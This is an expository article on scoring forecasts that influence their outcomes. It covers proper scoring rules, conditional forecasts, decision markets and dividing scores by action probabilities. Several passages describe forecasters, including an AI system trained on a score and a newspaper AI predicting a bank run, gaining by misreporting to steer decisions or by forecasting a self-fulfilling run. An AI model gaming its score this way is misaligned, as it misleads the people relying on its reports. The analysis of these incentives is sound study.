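# Inverse Probability Weighting for Scoring and Training Forecasts That Influence Their Outcomes

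## Why ordinary scores fail when a forecast changes the outcome

Inverse probability weighting is a statistical correction for data in which some observations were more likely to be recorded than others. It weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of being recorded, so that observations unlikely to be recorded also represent similar ones that are missing. Statisticians use it for surveys with uneven response rates and for medical records in which doctors chose who got which drug. Data are also missing when someone acts on a forecast, because only the outcome of the chosen action is observed. A forecaster paid for accuracy may therefore distort the forecast to bring about an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Inverse probability weighting is one way to remove this incentive.

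### Paying for an honest probability

A *principal* wants to know how likely an event is and asks a *forecaster* who knows more, such as a human expert or an AI system trained to maximise a score. The two agree in advance on a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a score. The forecaster knows the true probability $p$ and reports a probability $f$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The *Brier loss* is $(f-y)^2$, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The *Brier score* is the negative of this loss.

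A scoring rule is *proper* if a correct forecast earns the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if only a correct forecast does. To check Brier's rule, note that the event happens with probability $p$ and then costs the forecaster $(1-f)^2$; otherwise the cost is $f^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (p-f)^2.$$

The second term is zero only at $f=p$, so the rule is strictly proper. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25. The absolute error $|f-y|$ is not proper, because under it the forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30.

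The first term on the right, $p(1-p)$, is called the *entropy*. It is the part of the expected loss that even a correct forecast incurs, because the event is uncertain. It peaks at 0.25 for a coin flip, falls to 0.1875 at $p=0.25$ and is zero when the outcome is certain. The second term, $(p-f)^2$, is called the *divergence* and is the part due to the forecast's error. Other proper rules split in the same way. For the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the two parts are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

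Honesty is optimal here only if the forecaster is risk-neutral and maximises expected payment, and if the forecast does not affect $p$. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) surveys what goes wrong without the first assumption. John McCarthy stated the second explicitly in an early paper on the subject in 1956, and most later work has kept it without comment. While the second assumption holds, entropy is fixed, and the forecaster can lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence. Once the forecast can change $p$, the forecaster can also lower the expected loss by choosing a forecast that reduces the entropy.

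### Forecasts that refute themselves

A forecast that affects the outcome it predicts is a *performative forecast*. Performativity can tempt the forecaster to lie and, worse, can make every possible forecast wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster announces the probability of a large wave of infections. If the announced probability exceeds one half, the government imposes social distancing and the wave does not come. Otherwise, the government does nothing and the wave comes. The true probability is therefore 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 after any other forecast, so no forecast is correct.

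The same problem arises when those outcomes are uncertain. Suppose distancing only cuts the chance of a wave from 0.8 to 0.25. If the forecast is 0.8, the government imposes distancing and the actual chance becomes 0.25. If the forecast is 0.25, the government does not act and the chance stays at 0.8.

The jump at one half causes the trouble in both versions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats a correct performative forecast as a fixed point, a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs given that it has been issued. If the true probability responds continuously to the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. For a single yes-or-no event, the graph of the true probability against the forecast is then a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to its right edge, so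 it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

But a forecaster scored by a proper rule need not report a fixed point. Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. The response curve they chose has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier loss, a forecast of 90% is correct and has an expected loss of 0.09. By their formula, a forecast of 100% raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The rule therefore favors predicting a certain run, even though that forecast is false and about the worst thing the newspaper could print.

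The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are response curves with a single fixed point where the forecaster scores better by reporting something else. For smooth responses drawn at random, under mild conditions, the optimal report almost surely differs from the fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. In 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the distribution it produced was 0.10. These are toy models, and they don't show how much real forecasts change outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) reports a similar result in a narrower model of one yes-or-no event. Unless the true probability is 0.5, the honest report is not even a local optimum under any strictly proper rule, whatever penalty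 the principal sets for a discovered misreport.

### One forecast for each action

The Covid forecaster was stuck because the question combined two different futures. The principal can instead ask how likely a large wave is with distancing and how likely it is without. A *conditional forecast* is a set of forecasts, one for each possible *action* $a$. The scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures for several levels of emissions, have the same form. In the first Covid example, the probabilities are 0 with distancing and 1 without. The government sees both forecasts and chooses distancing, and no large wave occurs, as forecast.

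This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, a condition Boeken and colleagues call *forecast-invariance*. The condition can fail, for example when people read that a wave is likely without distancing and stay at home whatever the government does. The forecast for "no distancing" then changes the probability it states.

How much hangs on the condition is the subject of their first theorem. Suppose one knows which variables can influence which, and nothing about the size or shape of those influences. Many possible worlds fit such a diagram. Boeken and colleagues prove that four statements about it are equivalent:

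- every world that fits the diagram has a correct conditional forecast;
- every such world has a conditional forecast that is correct at least for the actions that can occur;
- forecast-invariance holds in every such world;
- the action screens the outcome off from the forecast: all influence of the forecast on the outcome runs through the action, and no hidden common cause links action and outcome.

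The surprising part is that the second statement implies the fourth, and the proof uses the same idea as the Covid story. If the forecast can influence the outcome by a route that bypasses the action, one can construct a world in which this influence makes every conditional forecast wrong. In that world, the outcome follows a certain distribution if that distribution appears nowhere in the conditional forecast, and a different one if it does.

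The theorem concerns what a diagram alone guarantees, so a particular world may have a correct forecast without forecast-invariance, as in the bank example. But a principal who is sure only of the diagram has to close the forecast's side routes to the outcome, either by showing the forecast only to the decision maker or by widening the condition ("no distancing, and people go out as usual"). Boeken and colleagues concede that assuming forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

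### A reason to steer the decision

A forecaster paid for accuracy may not give the correct answer even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A principal chooses between two actions. Success has probability 0.5 under action 0 and 0.25 under action 1, and forecast-invariance holds. Only the forecaster knows these probabilities. The principal wants success, so they take the action with the higher forecast, observe whether it succeeds, and charge the forecaster the Brier loss on the forecast for that action.

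An honest forecaster reports a success probability of 0.5 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1. The principal takes action 0, and the expected loss is 0.25, all of it from the randomness of the outcome (entropy). A forecaster who instead reports 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1 leads the principal to take action 1, where the forecast is exactly right and the expected loss is 0.1875. Understating action 0 thus cuts the forecaster's expected loss by a quarter and halves the principal's chance of success.

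The false report of 0.2 for action 0 is never tested, because nobody takes that action. A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that has positive probability once the forecast is out, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about every action that has zero probability. The report of 0.2 and 0.25 is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong, so a principal who checked the record would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Which actions have positive probability depends on the forecast itself, so by lying about action 0, the forecaster prevents the observations that would expose the lie.

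Let $\pi(a \mid f)$ be the *action probability*, the chance that the principal takes action $a$ after seeing the conditional forecast $f$. Let $p_a$ be the true chance of success under $a$ and $f_a$ the forecast for it. The forecaster's expected loss is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid f)\,\bigl[\,p_a(1-p_a) + (p_a - f_a)^2\,\bigr].$$

The action probabilities depend on $f$ because the principal uses the forecast to choose an action. If they did not, the forecaster could do no better than to set each $f_a$ equal to $p_a$, and the ordinary score would work. Instead, the forecaster can improve its score by shifting probability from actions with high entropy to actions with low entropy. This favours predictable actions in general, as Hudson (2024) also observes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, whether or not they are good. The forecaster would prefer an action with a 2% chance of success to either of the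 two in the example.

Othman and Sandholm analysed this conflict in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), for a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. A *decision rule* turns forecasts into an action, and this one is deterministic. They showed that, under this decision rule, no symmetric scoring rule can both make honesty optimal and ensure that misreporting the forecast for the action taken lowers the expected score. A symmetric scoring rule, such as the Brier score, treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 0.7 scores the same after a success as a forecast of 0.3 does after a failure.

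Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of a correct forecast is a strictly convex function of the true probability (Savage, 1971). If the rule is also symmetric, this function has equal values at $p$ and $1-p$, so its minimum is at 0.5. In the running example, an honest forecaster leads the principal to choose the action with a 0.5 probability of success, and so gets the lowest expected score a correct forecast can have. The forecaster would get a higher expected score by steering the principal to the action with a 0.25 probability of success. Asymmetric rules that give extra reward for success can avoid this problem, provided the principal follows the decision rule in the example.

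Lopsided rules also cannot ensure honest forecasts for the actions not taken. Boeken and colleagues extend another of Othman and Sandholm's results to show that, when the principal always takes the action that looks best, a proper rule can let those forecasts affect the payment only through the choice of action, so the forecaster gains nothing by getting them exactly right. With a deterministic decision rule, the principal can at most make honest reports about the rejected actions optimal, but not uniquely so.

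### Why random choice alone does not help

One response is to use a decision rule with *full support*, which gives every action a probability above zero, whatever the forecast. Any forecast might then be checked, so a forecaster who lies about action 0 risks a lower score. But lying can still give the forecaster a higher expected score than honesty.

Boeken and colleagues show this with a second decision rule for the same two actions. The principal takes action 1 if the forecast for action 0 is at most 0.4 and the forecast for action 1 is at least 0.4, and takes action 0 otherwise. Boeken and colleagues designed this rule to be related to the self-defeating prophecy, but it is also a plausible way to decide. Action 0 is the default, and the principal switches only if its forecast is low and the forecast for action 1 is high enough.

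Without any randomness in the rule, an honest report of 0.5 and 0.25 leads to action 0 and an expected loss of 0.25. Action 1 is easier to predict, but to reach it the forecaster has to report a probability of at least 0.4 for it instead of the true 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both actions gives an expected loss of 0.21, of which 0.1875 is entropy and 0.0225 is divergence. This is lower than the honest loss because the reduction in entropy exceeds the added divergence. The optimal report is therefore wrong about the action that the principal actually takes, so it is not even observationally correct.

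Now suppose the principal ignores the forecasts one time in three and picks an action by flipping a fair coin. After an honest report, action 0 has probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and action 1 has probability 1/6. The expected loss is 5/6 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0.1875, or about 0.240. After a report of 0.4 for both, the probabilities swap. The expected loss for action 0 is now 0.26, because its forecast is off by 0.1, and the total is 1/6 × 0.26 + 5/6 × 0.21, or about 0.218, so lying still gives a lower expected loss than honesty.

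| Decision rule | Forecasts for actions 0 and 1 | Chance of action 1 | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast wins | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0 | 0.250 |
| Higher forecast wins | 0.2 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.188 |
| Threshold rule | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0 | 0.250 |
| Threshold rule | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.210 |
| Threshold rule, one choice in three random | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 1/6 | 0.240 |
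| Threshold rule, one choice in three random | 0.4 and 0.4 | 5/6 | 0.218 |

Dishonest forecasts can also score better than honest ones without a threshold. Suppose the principal goes back to taking the action with the higher forecast, but still decides one choice in three by coin flip. The forecaster does best by reporting about 0.29 for both actions, with a slightly higher forecast for action 1. Its expected loss is then about 0.207, compared with 0.240 for honest forecasts. Randomization makes the problem worse in one respect, because the forecast for action 1 was exact without it and now both forecasts are wrong. The forecaster has to hedge against being scored on action 0 while keeping the forecast for action 1 higher.

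Making more choices at random shrinks the gain from misreporting. In this example, honest reporting has the lower expected loss once the principal makes more than about 71% of choices by coin toss under the threshold rule, or about 76% under the higher-forecast rule. Other decision rules require even more randomness. If the principal tosses the coin 90% of the time and otherwise takes action 1 whenever the forecast for that action is at least 0.3, reporting 0.3 instead of the true 0.25 still lowers the expected loss from 0.222 to 0.217. For any share of random choices below 100%, misreporting still lowers the expected loss if the threshold is close enough above 0.25.

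The second theorem of Boeken and colleagues shows that the failure is general. It concerns scoring rules that depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. Suppose that, under such a scoring rule, some wrong forecast of an easy event has a higher expected score than a correct forecast of a hard event, but a lower one than a correct forecast of the easy event. Then the scoring rule is not observationally proper across all worlds in which forecast-invariance holds, because in some of them no observationally correct forecast achieves the best expected score. This is true even if we consider only deterministic decision rules, or only decision rules with full support.

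The condition is easy to meet. In the running example, the hard event is success under action 0, the easy event is success under action 1, and the wrong forecast is 0.4. The expected scores are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.1875, in the order the condition requires. The logarithmic score also meets the condition, because some events are harder to predict than others and a slightly wrong forecast lowers the expected score very little.

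The proof constructs a decision rule that rewards a particular wrong forecast with the easy action. The principal takes the easy action if the forecaster reports exactly that forecast for it, and takes the hard action after any other report, including the correct one. In the version with full support, the principal follows this rule half the time and otherwise draws an action from a fixed distribution that gives every action some chance. When the draw picks the easy action, the wrong forecast scores worse on average than the correct one would. If the distribution picks the easy action rarely enough, this penalty is smaller than the gain from reaching the easy action more often. In the running example, the gain is larger whatever the distribution.

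Perhaps no principal would adopt a rule like that. The theorem concerns the worst case and shows that no single formula of the ordinary kind is safe for every decision rule, though some may be safe for particular rules. But the Brier score also fails for the higher-forecast rule, which is about the most natural one there is. A principal may even benefit from a rule that invites misreporting. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study a related set-up that includes the oversight of AI agents. They prove that the approval rule that serves the principal best makes honest reports suboptimal for an agent who wants approval.

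The ordinary score gives the forecaster the same loss for an outcome whether the principal was nearly certain to take the action or had only a one-in-six chance of taking it. A principal who knows the action probabilities can divide the score by the probability of the action taken, which cancels the factor $\pi(a \mid f)$ in the expected loss. A principal who sees many outcomes of the same forecast can instead estimate the divergence and penalize the forecaster only for that.

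## Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed that dividing the score by the action probability makes honesty optimal, whichever strictly proper scoring rule the principal starts from. With one forecaster, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The principal publishes a strictly proper scoring rule $s$ and a decision rule with full support.
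2. The forecaster reports a conditional forecast $f$, which contains a forecast $f_a$ for each action.
3. The principal applies the decision rule to $f$ and computes the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid f)$.
4. The principal draws an action $a$ with these probabilities and carries it out.
5. Both observe the outcome $y$.
6. The principal pays the forecaster $s(f_a, y)/\pi(a \mid f)$.

The payment in the last step is the *weighted score*. An action's score counts six times if the action had one chance in six of being drawn, and 1.2 times if it had five chances in six. The draw is binding, so a principal who draws an unpromising action has to take it.

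### Why the probabilities cancel

Let $p_a(y)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$ under action $a$. The forecaster's expected payment is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_a \pi(a\mid f)\,\sum_y p_a(y)\,\frac{s(f_a,y)}{\pi(a\mid f)}\\
&=\;\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid f)}{\pi(a\mid f)}\,\sum_y p_a(y)\,s(f_a,y)\\
&=\;\sum_a \sum_y p_a(y)\,s(f_a,y).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line averages the payment over the principal's draw and over the outcomes of the action drawn. The action probability does not depend on the outcome, so moving it out of the inner sum gives the second line. Full support means that this probability is never zero, so it cancels with the same probability in the denominator.

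The remaining expression is a sum over all the actions, including those the principal will not take. Each term is the ordinary expected score of one forecast $f_a$ against the true distribution for that action. Because $s$ is strictly proper, $f_a = p_a$ is the only report that maximizes the term, and no other term contains $f_a$. The forecaster therefore does best by getting every forecast right. The report still influences which action the principal takes, but the forecaster gains nothing from this influence because the expected payment does not depend on the action probabilities.

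In the running example, reporting 0.4 for both actions had a lower expected loss than the honest report under the threshold rule, even when a coin flip decided one choice in three. With weights, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and reporting 0.4 for both has an expected loss of 0.26 + 0.21 = 0.47. The difference of 0.0325 is the sum of the two squared errors, 0.1² and 0.15². It would be the same if the coin decided one choice in a hundred, or all of them.

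Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each midterm. If the assistant picks some questions more often than others, students will focus on those. But if every question has a nonzero probability of being picked, and the assistant divides the mark by that probability, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

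### Paying several forecasters in turn

Chen and colleagues designed the method for *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Such a market opens with an initial conditional forecast, and experts take turns replacing the current forecast with their own. Each expert receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, and so earns money by improving the forecast and loses it by making the forecast worse. The intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the principal's total payment is the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, however many experts took part. Hanson suggested voiding all bets on the actions not taken, which brings back the experts' incentive to steer the decision.

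Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish on time. The market's current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. The last expert to report believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The example doesn't use a particular scoring rule, but the expert's expected gain is easy to compute with the Brier score. An expert who believes $p$ and moves a forecast from $g$ to $f$ expects to gain $(p-g)^2-(p-f)^2$. The expert therefore expects to gain 0.1² = 0.01 by correcting A's forecast, but only if the manager hires A.

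If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not improve, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager hires A and the expert expects to earn 0.01. The expert is not penalized for the false forecast for B because nobody will test it.

Now suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other developer one time in ten. Without weights, the honest report is worth 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Lowering B's forecast to 65% is worth 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.0225 = 0.00675, so lying is still worth more. With weights, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 cancel, so the honest report is worth 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 and the lie is worth 0.01 − 0.0225 = −0.0125.

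| Payment | Hiring rule | Report for A and B | Chance that A gets the job | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Higher forecast | 70% and 80% (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Higher forecast | 70% and 65% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | Higher forecast nine times in ten | 70% and 80% (honest) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary | Higher forecast nine times in ten | 70% and 65% | 0.9 | 0.00675 |
| Weighted | Any rule with full support | 70% and 80% (honest) | any | 0.01 |
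| Weighted | Any rule with full support | 70% and 65% | any | −0.0125 |

A smaller lie does not help. To change the ranking, the expert has to report less than 70% for B, which lowers the expected score by more than 0.1² = 0.01 and so cancels everything the expert gained on A.

In another example from the 2014 article, ordinary payments reward an expert for a lie that leads a company to make the worse investment. The company will invest in solar or wind energy, and the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will switch to wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the report didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company will stay with solar and the expert will earn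 about 0.11 on the Brier score. (The article's figure, 2/9, is twice as large because its scoring rule counts both outcomes.) With weights, the honest report earns about 0.11 whatever the company does, and the lie loses about 0.05.

A false forecast can also survive in a market with ordinary payments. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, recount an example from Othman and Sandholm. The market gives two actions success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, but an expert believes the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75. The expert reports 0.81 for the second action so that the principal takes it and pays for the improvement over 0.3. A later expert with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting 0.81 to 0.75, because the principal would then take the first action. Under weighted payments, the correction is always worth 0.06² = 0.0036, so an expert has a reason to make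 it.

In a market, the principal applies the decision rule to the final forecast, which early experts cannot know. They do not need to know it, because the principal divides the scores of the new forecast and the one it replaces by the same final probability, which cancels in expectation whatever its value. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) requires forecasters to believe only that the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a probability above zero. In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues go further and let the principal read the final forecast first, then choose any action probabilities above zero and pay accordingly. The method therefore does not require the principal to publish the decision rule in advance.

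The expected payments are the same as in a set of separate prediction markets, one for each action, in which the principal could observe the outcome of every action. Chen and colleagues extend this from the simple weighted score to every strictly proper decision market with a differentiable scoring rule. Each such market has a corresponding set of strictly proper prediction markets in which any new forecast has the same expected score, given the same previous forecast, so a risk-neutral expert would be indifferent between the decision market and the prediction markets.

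Because of this equivalence, decision markets share the weaknesses of prediction markets. Honesty is optimal for each report considered alone, a property called *myopic incentive compatibility*, but an expert who reports twice may do better by first misleading the others and then being paid for correcting the forecast. Earlier work found conditions under which a prediction market's final forecast still combines everything the experts know, at least in the limit of many rounds. The 2014 article extends these results to decision markets where an expert's information about one action is independent of what happens under the others. It leaves open the case where information about one action is also informative about another. That case must be common, since anyone who knows that a project is harder than it looks has learned something about how both developers would do.

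### Why every action needs a chance

The construction shows that full support is sufficient for a strictly proper decision market. Chen and colleagues also prove that it is necessary, whatever payment formula the principal uses, even one that depends on the action probabilities and on the forecasts for every action, including those not taken.

The proof is short, especially in its 2014 form. Suppose that some final forecast gives action $k$ a probability of zero, and that two experts disagree only about $k$. If the final forecast is held fixed, any report made earlier in the market has the same expected payment for both experts, because their beliefs differ only about outcomes that cannot occur. The same reports are therefore optimal for both. This contradicts strict properness, which requires each expert's only optimal report to be their own belief.

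This rules out every deterministic decision rule and any random rule that sometimes assigns an action zero probability. Payments that are proper but not strictly proper are still possible under these rules. For example, a fixed fee is proper under every decision rule, but it gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

Without full support, the weighted score can leave the forecaster indifferent or even reward dishonest reports. Boeken and colleagues apply it to the threshold rule without the coin. The principal takes the chosen action with probability 1, so dividing by that probability changes nothing, and reporting 0.4 for both actions still scores better than reporting honestly. In the proof, the probabilities cancel only for actions with positive probability. The other actions drop out of the sum, so the forecaster can still gain by influencing which action is taken.

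When the principal decides one choice in three by the coin, the weighted score in this example is strictly proper. Boeken and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove a general version in their own causal framework. If forecast-invariance holds and every action has a positive probability after every forecast, then weighting a strictly proper scoring rule makes the correct conditional forecast the only optimal one.

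They are also not quite right to describe the 2011 method as one for action probabilities that do not depend on the forecast. In the 2011 paper, the probabilities depend on the final forecast, and the principal knows them because the principal sets the decision rule. This matters because the principal needs weights only if the forecast influences these probabilities.

### The other scoring rules that work

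Dividing an ordinary score by the action probability gives the simplest strictly proper payment for a decision market. Chen and colleagues describe all strictly proper payments for these markets using convex functions, much as Savage did for ordinary scoring rules.

Savage's result can be pictured as a curve and its tangents when the forecast is for a single yes-or-no event. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a correct forecast when the true probability is $p$. For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at $p = 1/2$. A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $f$ expects a score equal to the height at $p$ of the tangent drawn at $f$. When $G$ is strictly convex, the curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the forecaster expects the highest score from reporting $p$. The gap at $p$ between the curve and the tangent drawn at $f$ is the divergence.

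For a conditional forecast, $G$ is a function of all the forecasts together. Write $f_b(z)$ for the forecast probability of outcome $z$ under action $b$, and $G_{b,z}(f)$ for the slope of $G$ at $f$ as that probability changes. (If $G$ has a kink at $f$, any supporting slope will do.) In the 2014 version of the theorem, a payment for the forecast $f$ is strictly proper exactly when the decision rule has full support and some strictly convex $G$ gives

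$$S(a,y) \;=\; G(f) \;-\; \sum_{b,z} G_{b,z}(f)\,f_b(z) \;+\; \frac{G_{a,y}(f)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Here, $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action under the final forecast. Only the last term depends on the action and the outcome. Averaging over both cancels $\pi(a)$ and leaves

$$G(f) \;+\; \sum_{b,z} G_{b,z}(f)\,\bigl(p_b(z)-f_b(z)\bigr),$$

which is the height at the truth of the tangent plane that touches $G$ at $f$. As in the case of a single event, this is highest when $f$ equals the truth.

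The converse starts from any strictly proper payment. For a given report, the expected payment is a linear function of the true probabilities. An honest expert's expected payment is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. This maximum is the required $G$, and its slopes recover the formula. The 2011 paper stated the converse only for differentiable scoring rules and left the proof to a longer version. The 2014 article proves it without that restriction.

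Some members of the family mix the actions together. In one example from the 2011 paper, $G$ is the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. If there are $m$ actions, the principal can pay

$$\frac{1}{m\,\pi(a)}\Bigl(2m\,f_a(y)-\sum_{b,z} f_b(z)^2\Bigr).$$

An expert's score after action $a$ then depends partly on the forecasts for actions the principal did not take. On average, the score is the same as if each action were scored separately with the quadratic rule.

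The theorem also shows that the weights are unavoidable, because in every strictly proper payment the part that depends on the outcome grows in inverse proportion to the action probability. Whatever the choice of $G$, a principal that wants to take bad actions very rarely must therefore accept very large payments when it does take one.

### What was known for a single forecaster

Earlier in 2011, Chen and Kash found all the proper scoring rules for a single forecaster whose own report determines the action probabilities. Their result covers any number of outcomes and every decision rule, deterministic or random, which answered a question about random rules that Othman and Sandholm had left open. Their formula has the same form as the one above, with $\pi(a \mid f)$ computed from the forecaster's report. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derived this formula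 as a special case of a general theorem about truthful reporting.

With a single forecaster, full support is sufficient but not quite necessary. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, a principal takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25 give action probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and an action with a forecast of zero is never taken. The principal pays twice the sum of the forecasts for a success and nothing for a failure, and in either case subtracts the sum of the squared forecasts. A forecaster who believes that an action succeeds with probability $p$ can expect to receive $p^2$ on account of that action by reporting honestly, and nothing by reporting 0. The principal therefore never has to test a report of zero, because a forecaster who thinks the action could succeed expects more from an honest report.

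Such exceptions are rare. Chen and Kash proved that no strictly proper payment exists if the forecaster can change the forecast for an excluded action without affecting the action probabilities. The 2014 article settles the remaining cases, which they left open, by characterizing every strictly proper payment for one forecaster. It also shows that the forecasts that exclude an action are *nowhere dense*, which implies that arbitrarily close to any such forecast there is another that gives every action a positive probability. Chen and colleagues doubt that this freedom to avoid some actions has any practical use.

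Chen and Kash showed that the single-forecaster result does not carry over to markets with the same decision rule and payment. Suppose the market forecast is 0.8 for one action and 0.7 for the other, and an expert arrives who believes exactly that. The expert should leave the forecast alone, but does best by changing both numbers to 0.75, for an expected gain of 0.005. The change lowers the expected score of the expert's own forecast from 1.13 to 1.125. But it also lowers the probability of the better action from 8/15 to 1/2, and this reduces the expected score of the old forecast, which the expert has to pay, from 1.13 to 1.12. Later experts with the same beliefs have no reason to change the forecast back, so the market would move from the right answer to a forecast that gives the principal no grounds for choosing between the two actions.

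The problem is that the payment scores each forecast as if that forecast had determined the action probabilities. Chen and Kash asked whether any random decision rule could give good incentives in a market, and the second 2011 paper answered within the year. If the principal uses the final action probabilities to score both the old and new forecasts, the old forecast's expected score is 1.13 whatever the expert does. Changing the forecasts from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.75 then lowers the expert's expected payment by 0.005.

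### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes forecast-invariance, meaning that the true probabilities $p_a(y)$ do not depend on $f$. The weights do not guarantee this. If developer B hears that the market gives B only a 65% chance, loses heart and works less, the expert's report changes the probability it describes. The expert can again gain by making outcomes more predictable, even though the weights cancel the action probabilities.

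Risk neutrality matters more with weights because they make payments more extreme. In the hiring example with the nine-in-ten rule, the honest expert usually receives nothing, because the manager usually hires B. If the draw picks A, the expert receives 0.7 if A finishes on time and pays 1.3 if A is late. The expert's average payment, including the draws that pick B, is 0.01. A risk-averse expert would raise A's forecast only part of the way from 60% to 70%, since the last few points add almost nothing to the expected payment but still add risk.

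Chen and colleagues also assume that the expert has no stake in the action apart from the payment. Suppose the expert is a friend of A's. Under the nine-in-ten rule, lowering the forecast for B to just below 70% raises A's chance of the job from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the expert's expected score by a little over 0.01. The expert gains by lying if A's being hired is worth more than about 0.0125 to them, in the same units as the score. The manager can raise this threshold by multiplying all payments by a constant, which costs more. The manager can also compensate the expert for outcomes of the decision that the expert dislikes. Craig Boutilier worked out how to do this in 2012, but only for events that do not depend on the action taken, as Chen and colleagues point out.

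Finally, the principal has to divide by the probabilities actually used to make the choice. If the manager announces the nine-in-ten rule but always hires the developer with the higher forecast, an expert who realizes this earns nothing by reporting honestly and 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, by lowering B's forecast to 65%. An expert has good reason to suspect this, because once the forecasts are in, the manager would rather hire the better developer than follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues call the required randomization "simply not credible behavior". *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) starts from the same objection and adds that making the bad choices very rare leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the principal.

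## Deciding how much to randomize

Full support only requires that every action have some chance of being chosen, so the principal still has to decide how large each chance should be. Giving bad actions a larger chance leads to worse decisions. In the running example, each percentage point of probability moved from action 0 to action 1 lowers the chance of success by a quarter of a point. But reducing the probability of a bad action increases its weight, which raises the maximum the principal may have to pay.

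The average payment stays the same because the weights cancel the action probabilities. A risk-neutral principal with unlimited funds would therefore always gain by making the bad actions rarer, as long as their probability stays above zero. The problem has an optimal solution only if there is a limit on what the principal can pay.

### How large a payment can become

The *worst-case loss* is the most that the principal may have to pay all the forecasters together. Suppose a market opens with a forecast $g_a$ for action $a$ and closes with $f_a$. If the principal takes $a$ and observes $y$, the total payment is

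$$\frac{s(f_a,y)-s(g_a,y)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Under the Brier score, if the opening forecast is 0.5, the final forecast is 0.6 and the action succeeds, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The principal then pays 0.9 if the action's probability of being chosen was 0.1, 9 if it was 0.01, and 90 if it was 0.001. The numerator does not shrink with this probability, so no reserve is large enough for every case. If the final forecast is correct, the average payment for this action is still 0.01, because large payments become proportionally rarer. Forecasters can also face large losses, since if the action fails they owe the principal 0.11 divided by the probability, or 11 when the probability is 0.01.

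Chen and colleagues state, as a corollary of their general formula, that the worst-case loss is unbounded if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. They omit the proof, and the claim needs a qualification. If the probability approaches zero only as the final forecast approaches the opening one, the numerator shrinks too, and the payment can stay bounded.

### Fitting the probabilities to a budget

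That qualification matters for the decision rule that Chen and colleagues recommend to a principal who can pay at most $b$. The payment above must not exceed $b$ for any outcome, so each action needs a probability of at least

$$\pi_{\min}(a) \;=\; \max_y \frac{s(f_a,y)-s(g_a,y)}{b}.$$

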